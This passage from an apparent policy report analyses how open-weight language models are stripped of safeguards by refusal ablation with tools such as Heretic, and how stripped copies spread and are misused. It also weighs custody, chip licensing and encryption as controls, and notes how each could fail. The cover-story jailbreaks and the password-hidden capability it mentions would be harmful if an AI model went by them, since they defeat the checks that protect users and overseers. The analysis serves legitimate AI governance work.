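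In the deterrence model, c is the cost of stripping a model and F(c) is the share of would-be modifiers that it deters. Let d be the cost of finding and running a copy that someone else has stripped, again counting time and skill as money. Once such a copy is public, people will choose whichever route is cheaper, so the number who go ahead rises from N × (1 − F(c)) to

N × (1 − F(min(c, d)))

In the earlier example of 1,000 people, 900 of whom would spend no more than $20, only ten strip the model if doing so costs $5,000. But if one of them publishes his stripped copy and d is $2, all 1,000 can have one. A better defence that raised c to $50,000 would not deter the other 990, because they would not have to pay c.

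A high cost still helps in one way, because fewer people have a stripped copy to publish. If k people strip the model and each independently publishes the result with probability r, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − (1 − r)^k. The table gives the average number of people who get a stripped copy when d is close to zero.

| Cost of stripping | People who strip the model | Average number of users, if each has a 1% chance of publishing | Average number of users, if each has a 10% chance |
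|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| $500 | 100 | about 670 | practically 1,000 |
| $5,000 | 10 | about 105 | about 655 |

These averages combine two very different outcomes. With a $5,000 barrier, only ten people have the stripped model unless someone publishes it, in which case anyone can get it.

How likely people are to publish a stripped model depends on their motives. A criminal gang that had spent $5,000 might keep its copy private, but a hobbyist often wants to share. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a free program that strips models automatically. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, he objects that a few big companies decide what is acceptable, and warns against letting only the powerful have unrestricted models. Someone who strips a model and shares it with casual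 users may therefore intend no harm.

Publication matters most for harms that many ordinary people can cause. In the earlier example of a biological weapon, giving the other 990 people a copy hardly changes the chance of a catastrophe if ability is concentrated in the ten biggest spenders, but makes one nearly certain if everyone is equally able.

Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* argues that murderous doctors are rare partly because the long process of learning medicine also instils a moral code. If that is right, the years of study once needed to strip a model may have screened out some of the people most likely to misuse it, whereas downloading a stripped copy requires no such training.

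### From one copy to thousands

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how stripped copies spread. The researchers searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and had a language model sort the results. They counted 3,471 original stripped models and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 per original.

Repackaging lowers d. The repackager stores each weight less precisely, so that the model fits on an ordinary computer, and saves it in a format that home software can read. Usually a different person removed the safeguards. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that stripped models and 1,011 that repackaged them, and only 24% of the accounts that stripped models also repackaged them. One account, mradermacher, made 36% of the repackaged copies and takes requests from the public. Another, huihui-ai, published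 192 stripped models, which other people turned into roughly 1,800 copies.

10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use, recommend or default to a stripped model. Of these, 43% mention Ollama, a program that can download and run a model with a single command, and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. Dolphin, a family of stripped models, powers 30% of the projects, largely because Ollama offers it by default.

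The timing of this growth suggests that d matters more than c. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The increase sped up in mid-2025, as Ollama matured. Heretic made stripping easy only that November, after which the output of newly stripped models rose from about 89 a month to 338. This evidence rests only on timing, and projects built on ordinary models may have multiplied just as fast.

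### What the counts and downloads measure

In a late 2025 talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper put the number of stripped models at about 7,000 and invited his audience to check by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated". Abliteration is the hobbyists' name for refusal ablation. By May 2026, according to Michigan Public, the site listed over 6,000 abliterated models alone, up from about 600 in 2024.

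A search like Casper's overstates the number of distinct models. When 10a Labs ran a similar search with more terms, its classifier rejected 30% of the results as irrelevant. Only 28% of the remaining results were original stripped models, and most of the others were repackaged copies. Nobody checked the classifier's decisions by hand, so these shares are approximate too.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead traced which models and training data each model came from. It identified 11,598 uncensored models, but its definition includes models that never had safeguards to remove. The most downloaded model on its list, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, which its developer released without safeguards. The paper's download totals are therefore a poor measure of demand for stripped copies.

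The figure for Heretic is more relevant. Akerman, a law firm summarising the Financial Times investigation, reports Weidmann's claim that people had used his tool to make over 3,500 variants, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. Weidmann has an interest in the tool looking popular, and the number of downloads is not the number of users. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, explains that Hugging Face does not publish downloads per person. Someone who runs a model on a new rented machine each day may add to the count every time, while a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers who are not counted.

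Heretic appeared in November 2025, and its variants had 13 million downloads by late May 2026, or about two million a month in total. The original gpt-oss-120b alone had more than three million a month. Stripped copies are therefore a modest share of downloads, but far more people download them than make them. Even if each person accounted for 100 downloads, 130,000 people would have downloaded a Heretic variant, over 100 times the number of accounts that 10a Labs found publishing stripped models of any kind.

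### How soon the first copy appears

Weidmann told the Financial Times that he removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to Akerman. This is a single, self-reported case, and Weidmann already had a finished tool and strong reason to be first. The 90 minutes also covers only the removal of the safeguards. A casual user would still have to wait for someone to publish a copy, and probably for someone else to compress it.

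The largest models probably take longer. Anthropic's first attempt on GLM-5.3 needed as much computing as 64 chips can do in a day and a half. "At once" is therefore accurate for a model that a hobbyist can strip at home, but one of the largest could take days or weeks.

Researchers could go beyond these single cases by using Hugging Face's record of when each repository appeared. They could match every stripped copy to its original and report the typical delay by model size. That would be more useful to a regulator than another count of stripped models, because it would show how long a defence delays the appearance of stripped copies.

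### Paying someone else to run it

Casual users do not need a computer that can run a stripped model, because the company Venice.ai sells access to such models alongside ordinary ones. 10a Labs lists Venice.ai's price for one stripped model as 20 cents per million tokens of input, so sending it 100,000 words would cost about three cents, plus a charge for the answers. Venice.ai also commissioned a model from Dolphin's creator. It reportedly refuses 2.2% of requests, and other people have since made 73 repackaged copies of it.

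Lin and colleagues found 52 web services running on uncensored models, most of them for sexual role-play. One, Muah.AI, had over 14,000 active users and charged $19.99 to $99.99 a month. They also found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. About 20 promoted applications, and in the rest experienced users explained to beginners how to build their own instead of paying. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that underground marketplaces now sell jailbroken models, custom models and AI hacking services.

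### Hardware, quality and malware

The largest models are still expensive to run. If a stripped model needs 16 high-end chips at $2 an hour each, it costs $32 an hour, and 900 of the 1,000 people in the example won't pay that much. But many stripped models are far smaller. In 10a Labs' collection, 41% have between three and eight billion weights, few enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the company Censys, found 175,000 publicly reachable computers running open models. That count includes models with their safeguards intact, but it suggests that people no longer need to be specialists to run an open model.

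The hardware barrier also depends on people having to run the model themselves. A service can share the same 16 chips among many customers and charge each of them cents. Venice.ai already sells a version of a smaller Z.AI model that someone stripped with Heretic, and it or a less scrupulous company could do the same with a larger one.

Stripped copies often still refuse some unsafe requests. Sokhansanj tested a selection and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests on average, against 18.8% for unmodified models. In Lin and colleagues' tests, the figures were 69% and 23%. A user who picks a copy at random should expect it to refuse between a quarter and a third of such requests, but can reword a request or download another copy for free. A more serious limit is that models that run at home tend to contain less knowledge, as Dombrowski and colleagues' biology scores showed.

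A file from a stranger may also carry malware. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined this risk in the 4,023 most downloaded repositories on Hugging Face, though popular repositories are a poor guide to an obscure copy from an anonymous account. In the deterrence model, the risk adds its expected cost to d. If the download is otherwise free, a 1% chance of losing $1,000 adds $10, which would not deter someone willing to spend $20. Users probably worry even less when the copy comes from a well-known account that has published thousands of them.

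### What hosting sites allow and remove

Lin and colleagues consider stripped models a violation of Hugging Face's content policy, but they write that the site does not look for such models and acts only when users report them. It had flagged 16.5% of the models they identified with a label that warns visitors the model is unsuitable for some audiences but leaves it in place. According to Michigan Public's summary of the *International AI Safety Report*, sites like Hugging Face can restrict models trained specifically for "harmful purposes". A general assistant that no longer refuses does not clearly fit that description.

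GitHub hosts Heretic itself. Akerman quotes GitHub as saying that it allows code people could misuse because the code has educational value and is a net benefit to security researchers. This argument has some merit, since Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, also sees legitimate uses for stripped models in catching criminals and in security research.

Removing copies has had limited effect so far. The account Triangle104, which had made 936 repackaged copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but the researchers say its models persist elsewhere as further copies. Lin and colleagues found a third of the uncensored models they studied on at least one of five other sites, including 1,670 on ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs. Weidmann is preparing to keep Heretic available if the big sites start removing abliterated models.

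10a Labs nevertheless sees a weak point, because three accounts made 52% of the repackaged copies. Acting against those three would affect more of the supply than acting against three people who strip models. Others could take over, since much of the work is automatic, but a hosting site can deter casual users even if some copies remain, as long as finding one takes longer than they are willing to spend. If stripped models vanished from the search results of Hugging Face and Ollama, d might rise from $2 to $30 for a beginner, and 900 of the 1,000 would give up. The change would hardly affect someone on a hacking forum.

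### What the law could add

MacCarthy (2026) makes the legal version of this argument in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press. He proposes banning models that fail a government safety assessment. He argues that people would still need somewhere to download the weights or rent computers, and that American law can reach Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In his view, the ban would drive dangerous models underground and make them as unattractive to ordinary users as anything else on the dark web. He compares it to gun control, which many governments have found worthwhile even though some criminals still get guns.

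He concedes that American law cannot easily reach companies and computers abroad, and he proposes cooperation with other countries, above all China. The copies on ModelScope suggest that his ban would depend heavily on that cooperation. The ban targets models that fail their assessment, so if a model passed because it refused dangerous requests, the law would need a separate rule against its stripped copies, and someone would have to recognise those copies under new names.

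Existing legal limits have had little effect. Lin and colleagues studied 52 web services and found that 25 were using models commercially in breach of the models' licences. A ban backed by penalties might work better against such services, which have to advertise and take payments, than against people who swap files. In that case, it would mainly protect against the misuse of models too large to run at home.

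### What harm has followed

The clearest harm so far involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. In his talk, Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation's explanation that offenders prefer these models because they run offline on the offender's own device, with little chance of moderation or detection. Releasing the weights allows both modification and unmonitored use, and it is hard to say how much each contributes to the harm.

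The evidence for text models is much thinner. 10a Labs classified 25% of its 1,643 GitHub projects as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. Two security professionals working with Lin read 229 such projects, found that 14 (6%) were built for malicious services, and judged most of the rest benign. The two studies used different definitions and dates, but the gap shows how much the result depends on who classifies the projects. Both figures are shares of projects and don't measure the number of victims.

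Michigan Public describes the reports of misuse as anecdotal. In one, a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. In another, a user of a cybercrime forum who wanted to make scam calls with AI asked how to get around a model's safeguards. Somebody recommended Heretic, a tool for stripping them. The second case is unusually informative because the safeguards were evidently an obstacle for the user. It is unknown whether any scam calls followed.

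On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the lower cost of these attacks largely to widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The agency added that the attackers were not exploiting new kinds of weakness and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker lacked.

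None of this establishes that the attacks depended on removed safeguards. The resellers sell access to models that companies host, so some attackers evidently manage without a stripped copy. The hacking software began as a tool for authorised security tests, and a model may treat its requests as routine work. gpt-oss never refused in OpenAI's hacking tests, and a cover story was often enough to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, attributes the usefulness of open models in such attacks to their growing ability. It cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 was competitive with leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks. Investigators who recovered an attacker's model could compare its hash with the developer's and test whether the original would have refused. Until they do so routinely, the rise in attacks is stronger evidence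 that cheap, capable models help attackers than that stripped ones do.

### Which barriers remain

If a model runs on a home computer, a casual user only needs to know that stripped copies exist and spend perhaps an evening getting one to work. The resources needed to strip the model barely affect him because someone else has already done the work. For the largest models, hardware remains a barrier until someone sells access to a stripped copy.

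Filtering the training data is a stronger barrier, but publication weakens it too. If somebody spent $10,000 teaching a filtered model the missing biology and posted the result, the next person would only have to download it. So far, though, people publish stripped models mainly for conversation, role-play and programming, and a hobbyist has much less reason to restore knowledge about pathogens than to remove an irritating refusal.

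This makes it harder to state a test result as a price, because the price that matters to a casual user is the lower of c and d. Testers can estimate c before release, but they cannot measure d because nobody has published a stripped copy yet. After release, hosting sites, cloud companies and governments can raise or lower d without any change to the weights.

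## Whether control of the weights is enough

A developer that keeps its weights private has much less reason to worry about stripped copies, because nobody outside the company has a file to strip. People who think only custody matters would therefore have a verifier check little besides who holds the weights. That rule works only if outsiders can tell who holds the weights and the holder doesn't change the model after testing.

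### What custody requires

To prove custody to a sceptical regulator, a developer would have to list every copy of the weights and show that it stores each one securely. It would also need evidence that no copy has left or changed since the last inspection. The list could be long, because a company with millions of users runs the same model on many groups of chips at once and may also keep backups and let its researchers work with copies.

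The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem with plutonium in storage. Its inspectors cannot stand beside every container, so they measure the contents, close the container with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it, and leave cameras running. As long as the seals and cameras keep working, the inspectors treat the original measurement as still valid. They call this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they lose it and must measure again.

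If continuity of knowledge were applied to a model, a test result would stay valid for as long as the surveillance continued, rather than until a fixed date. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar routine for AI chips, in which inspectors count the chips in a data centre and then install cameras to make sure none leave.

The comparison with plutonium does not hold for theft. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how the agency also checks quantities. Each facility submits an itemised list of its nuclear material, and analysts compare the list with what inspectors find on site. If a facility started the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, received 20 and shipped 15, it should have 105. If inspectors find 97, 8 kilograms are missing.

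Copying a file leaves the original in place, so counting copies cannot reveal a stolen model. A company with 12 copies of its weights still has 12 after a thief makes another. Krawec compares this count to an inventory of a data centre's hardware, where stolen equipment would at least be missing. She thinks even a hardware inventory is unlikely soon, because no international body has the power to demand one.

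The difference matters most after a gap in monitoring. Suppose the cameras in a data centre fail for one night. The next morning an inspector can hash all 12 copies and confirm that nobody has altered them, but no inspection of the building can show that nobody took a copy away. Measuring plutonium again would show both whether it had been altered and whether any was missing.

Custody therefore depends on monitoring the data that leaves the data centre. Harack and colleagues describe a "digital perimeter", in which a data centre's equipment automatically produces a cryptographic commitment to the data it exchanges. The operator cannot alter this record afterwards without detection, and inspectors can check the record against what the operator says it sent.

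The size of a weights file also makes it easier to guard. If a data centre could send out only one megabit per second, the 60.8 gibibytes of gpt-oss-120b would take six days to leave, and a one-terabyte file would take about three months. The same connection could still carry roughly 30,000 tokens of ordinary text per second. This limit would slow a remote thief, but it would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

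Baker and colleagues propose adding evidence from people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies. States could start on these with relatively little preparation, whereas monitoring built into chips or attached to them needs much more research before it can withstand a state determined to get round it. But a whistleblower programme helps only if somebody who knows about a secret copy is willing to report it, and one person may be able to make the copy alone.

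### Two ways to control a trained model

Harack and colleagues see two general ways to prevent forbidden changes to a model. One is to keep all copies in a small number of verified locations. Each location would have either strict physical controls and no connection to outside networks, or a digital perimeter. The developer could keep the model there itself or transfer it securely to another institution. Cutting the network connection might suit a military model, but a model that answers the public online would need a digital perimeter.

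Scher and Thiergart propose a strict version, in which the weights stay in the data centre where they were trained, or in a few data centres at most. Anyone monitoring those buildings would then know where every copy was running. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of this as medium, meaning that it needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. They estimate that it would take one to five years to design and put in place.

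They have low confidence in such estimates, which assume political will comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The one to five years would start only once governments had made that commitment.

Most of the difficulty comes from the country that hosts the data centre. A company can protect its weights from foreign spies without convincing a foreign government that neither the company nor the company's own state has kept a secret copy. Scher and Thiergart want security strong enough to stop such insiders, perhaps with several countries working on it together. The host would then let foreigners into one of its most sensitive buildings, and any device they installed to monitor the weights could also be used to steal them.

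The other way to control a model is to make fine-tuning it about as expensive as training a similar one from scratch. It would then matter much less where the copies were. Existing defences fall far short of this and often add only a few dollars to an attacker's costs. A successful defence would also have to prevent direct edits to the weights, such as refusal ablation, which requires no training.

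Even a perfect defence, which made a model's refusals permanent, would have drawbacks, as Harack and colleagues point out. Users who discovered a hazard in the model could not train it away. Testers could not fine-tune the model either, so they would lose one of their main methods for finding out what it can do. For example, a developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability until someone enters a password, and fine-tuning might be the only way for testers to uncover it.

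A defence that blocked fine-tuning only on a few dangerous subjects would avoid some of these problems. Harack and colleagues do not know whether that is possible.

### What the custodian can change

A company with perfect custody can still alter its own model, as OpenAI did with the harmful GPT-4o update. Custody gives a verifier somewhere to check such changes, but somebody still has to check them. Harack and colleagues describe tools that could fit together as follows:

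1. The company writes a plan that names the starting weights, the training data, the method and the settings.
2. The verifier examines the plan in a facility that both sides trust.
3. If the plan follows the rules, the verifier issues a licence that unlocks the company's chips for that plan alone.
4. The company trains the model and keeps a full record, including intermediate versions of the weights.
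5. The verifier repeats parts of the training to confirm that the record leads to the finished weights.
6. The new weights receive their own hash and their own test.

Chips that could reliably enforce such a licence did not exist when Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025. Repeating the training is also awkward, because small differences between computers can produce slightly different weights. It would be simpler for a verifier to skip the licence and check the record only afterwards, but the company could then finish a forbidden training run before anyone caught it.

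Testing every new version would also take time. Testers spent several weeks trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. If a company changed its weights every week, it would create 52 versions a year, and testers working at that pace could finish only a few of them. The verifier would have to decide which changes were small enough to skip, and might skip a harmful one.

A dishonest custodian might also keep the tested model for inspections and run another for its customers. To catch this, Harack and colleagues suggest that the verifier send every declared chip, at unpredictable moments, a problem that it can solve only with the tested weights already in its memory. The chip would have perhaps 50 milliseconds to answer. Switching models would take at least several seconds, so a chip running a different model could not reply in time. Challenging all the chips at once would prevent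 one chip from answering for another. The verifier could check the answers later on a separate computer that holds a copy of the weights.

The method would work even if the company had extracted the secret keys that chips use to identify themselves. But nobody had yet designed a suitable problem. It would have to be quick enough not to disrupt the model's normal work and impossible to solve by a shortcut.

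### Customers who can change the model

A company that lets customers fine-tune a hosted model still controls the weights of every resulting version. The original weights are safe, but a customer may be using a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, as in the experiments that Casper and colleagues cite.

The company at least has a complete list of these versions, which nobody has for a released model. A verifier can therefore learn a lot from a random sample. If 1% of 5,000 customer versions had lost their safeguards, testing 300 chosen at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The company should commit to the list before the verifier chooses the sample, or it could leave out versions that have lost their safeguards. Harack and colleagues recommend the same order for checking a model's answers, which have to be sampled because testing them all would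 take too much computing.

Sampling shows whether the problem is common, but it could easily miss a single dangerous version. To catch it, the company would have to test each version before the customer could use it, or screen the customers and their training data. Control of the weights allows the company to take these precautions but doesn't guarantee that it will.

### How secure the weights are

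RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights defines five levels of attacker and a matching security level for each, from SL1 to SL5. A company at SL3 could probably stop the crime syndicates and insiders at the third level of attacker, but not the leading state-backed groups at the fourth. A company's claim that it controls its weights is therefore incomplete unless it gives the security level. SL3 may be enough for a model that only criminals would want, but not for one that could change the military balance, which might attract an attacker with a billion dollars.

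The question of shelf life therefore also applies to unreleased models. Suppose a company's security leaves a 5% chance each year that someone steals the weights undetected. The chance that no such theft has happened is 95% after one year, 77% after five years and 60% after ten. A regulator who wanted to be 90% sure that nobody else had the weights could rely on the company's custody for only about two years. Better security would lengthen this period, but the regulator would still have a reason to put a date on the certificate.

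Two incidents reported in October 2026 show how hard it is to estimate such a chance from outside. Tucker (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, reports that on September 30 OpenAI found a hidden audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting it, and the company fired him. OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

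The conference room had no security camera when someone planted the device. According to the criminal complaint, cameras elsewhere had recorded the engineer near the room nearly a dozen times in September, although he was not authorized to use it. OpenAI then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed him checking behind the television. In the inspectors' terms, OpenAI restored its surveillance of the room but could not recover what it had missed. The gap concerned conversations rather than weights, which a company would normally guard much more closely.

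The other incident was an intrusion at Anthropic. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found paths into Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the agents got in through third-party software. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had gained limited access but said they had not reached its model weights.

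That result is consistent with a company keeping its weights well apart from its business systems. It doesn't show how well the protection around the weights would have held up, because there is no sign that the agents tested it. Personnel records and internal messages could also help a later attacker decide whom to bribe or impersonate.

Neither company found any loss of weights, and no evidence suggests otherwise. But a foreign government would have to rely on the companies' own accounts. Copying weights leaves the originals in place, so a company that reports "no indications" of theft could have missed one if its logs and cameras were incomplete. Inspectors would need to see those records or have their own equipment on site before a custody claim could persuade a rival state.

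### Controlling the chips instead

Governments may not need to control who holds the weights if they can control the computers that run the models. Weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto a chip, so a government could in principle let anyone possess a copy while deciding which copies could run.

Harack and colleagues describe the parts of such a scheme. A registry would record each approved model's fingerprint, its developer, the tests it had passed and the computing that went into it. Chips could report the fingerprint of the model in their memory, or keep a log of every model they had loaded. In a stricter version, a chip would run at full power only with a signed licence for a particular model and use.

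The registry would have to list permitted models, because a list of forbidden ones would not include the fingerprint of a newly stripped copy. But a list of permitted models would also block every harmless modification until its maker had registered it. Someone who fine-tuned an open model on recipes or legal documents would need approval before running it in a governed data centre. Registering so many models would require either a great deal of testing or a quick procedure that might miss some stripped copies.

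If the scheme worked, a test result could still apply after the weights were released, because every copy running on the chips the scheme covered would be a tested version. A regulator could then tell a hospital or a bank which data centres to use, but would learn nothing about copies running elsewhere.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that restrictions covering nearly all AI chips would take two to six years, assuming great political will. Their preferred mechanism is a secure processor attached to each chip, inside an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with it. They think controlling a model that needs more than 64 of the most advanced chips might be feasible, though very difficult, and that controlling one that runs on consumer hardware is probably infeasible.

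Ordinary graphics cards and laptops are already in people's homes, and inspectors can't visit them all or attach a secure processor to each. Owners have no reason to volunteer, since the restriction would only limit what their computers can do. New laptops could include the mechanism, but old ones would keep working for years. Baker and colleagues' checks apply only to workloads that use thousands of AI chips, and many popular stripped models need just one.

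A released model can also end up beyond control as the number of chips needed to run it falls. Suppose that each year, better compression and larger chips together halve that number. A model that needs 64 chips today would run on a single chip in six years, so anyone who had saved the weights could wait until then to run it. Six years is about as long as the slower of Scher and Thiergart's estimates for putting the restrictions in place.

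Scher and Thiergart note that restrictions on data centres might still be useful when a home computer can run a model, but only slowly. Someone who wants a few answers can leave a laptop running overnight, but a group that wants to search millions of lines of code for security flaws, or to train the model further, would be hindered much more by losing access to faster chips.

Licensing also gives power to whoever issues the licences. A state that could refuse permits for another's chips might do so to win a trade dispute or a war. Harack and colleagues raise this concern about emergency shutdown systems, which an adversary could use as a weapon, and note that the politics of licensing depend on which side physically controls the system.

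### Between release and custody

Some arrangements would let people run a model on their own computers without being able to change its weights. In each, the developer or a verifier keeps control of something the model needs.

| Arrangement | What the user has | How the control could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Split model | Most of the weights | The user trains a replacement for the missing part |
| Encrypted weights | A file that only certain chips can read | Someone extracts the secret key from one of those chips |
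| Model locked to a device | A device that runs one model and no other | Someone opens the device without destroying its key |

In a split model, a monitored data centre keeps a small but essential part of the weights, such as one layer. The user's computer does the rest of the work, but has to send its intermediate results to the centre for processing. No one can run the model without the centre, so its operator knows about every use and can refuse it. Scher and Thiergart rate this as medium too, and estimate that it would take one to five years, as they do for confining the weights to a data centre.

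The split slows the model down, because a language model produces its answer one token at a time and each token would require an exchange with the centre. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer would take 50 seconds longer. The centre would also see intermediate numbers instead of readable questions and answers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that users send the text as well, and that the centre run the whole model on a small share of requests to check that the text matches the numbers.

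They worry more that somebody could reconstruct the missing part. If a model had 50 layers of equal size and the centre kept one, the user would have 98% of the weights. He could record what went into the missing layer and what came out, then train a new layer to do the same. That would probably take far less computing than training the whole model. Keeping more layers at the centre would make this harder, but the centre would then do more of the computing and the arrangement would become more like an ordinary hosted model.

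Another compromise is for the developer to encrypt the weights so that only chips with particular secret keys can decrypt them. Anyone can copy the encrypted file, but it is useless on other chips. If the approved chips also run only approved code, their owners can use the model but not fine-tune it. Harack and colleagues describe a version in which the developer and the verifier each hold a key, so that neither can decrypt the weights alone.

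The scheme depends on owners being unable to extract the keys from their own chips, though they have as much time and privacy as they like to try. Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would withstand physical attacks without much tougher hardware. Anyone who extracted the key from a single chip could decrypt the weights and publish them. If 10,000 chips could decrypt the weights and each independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of having its key extracted, the chance of at least one extraction would be 63%. A developer could reduce the risk by approving fewer chips, but then fewer people could use the model.

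Harack and colleagues sketch an even tighter arrangement for devices such as weapons, which must work outside a data centre. The chip sits inside an enclosure whose exact physical structure serves as the secret key, so opening or even slightly deforming the enclosure destroys the key. Once the model is installed, a switch blows fuses inside the chip so that nobody can install another.

They call this approach speculative and do not know whether such an enclosure could survive ordinary knocks and changes in the weather without ruining the device. It would also rule out updates, so if a flaw turned up after installation, the owner would have to replace the device or keep using it with the flaw.
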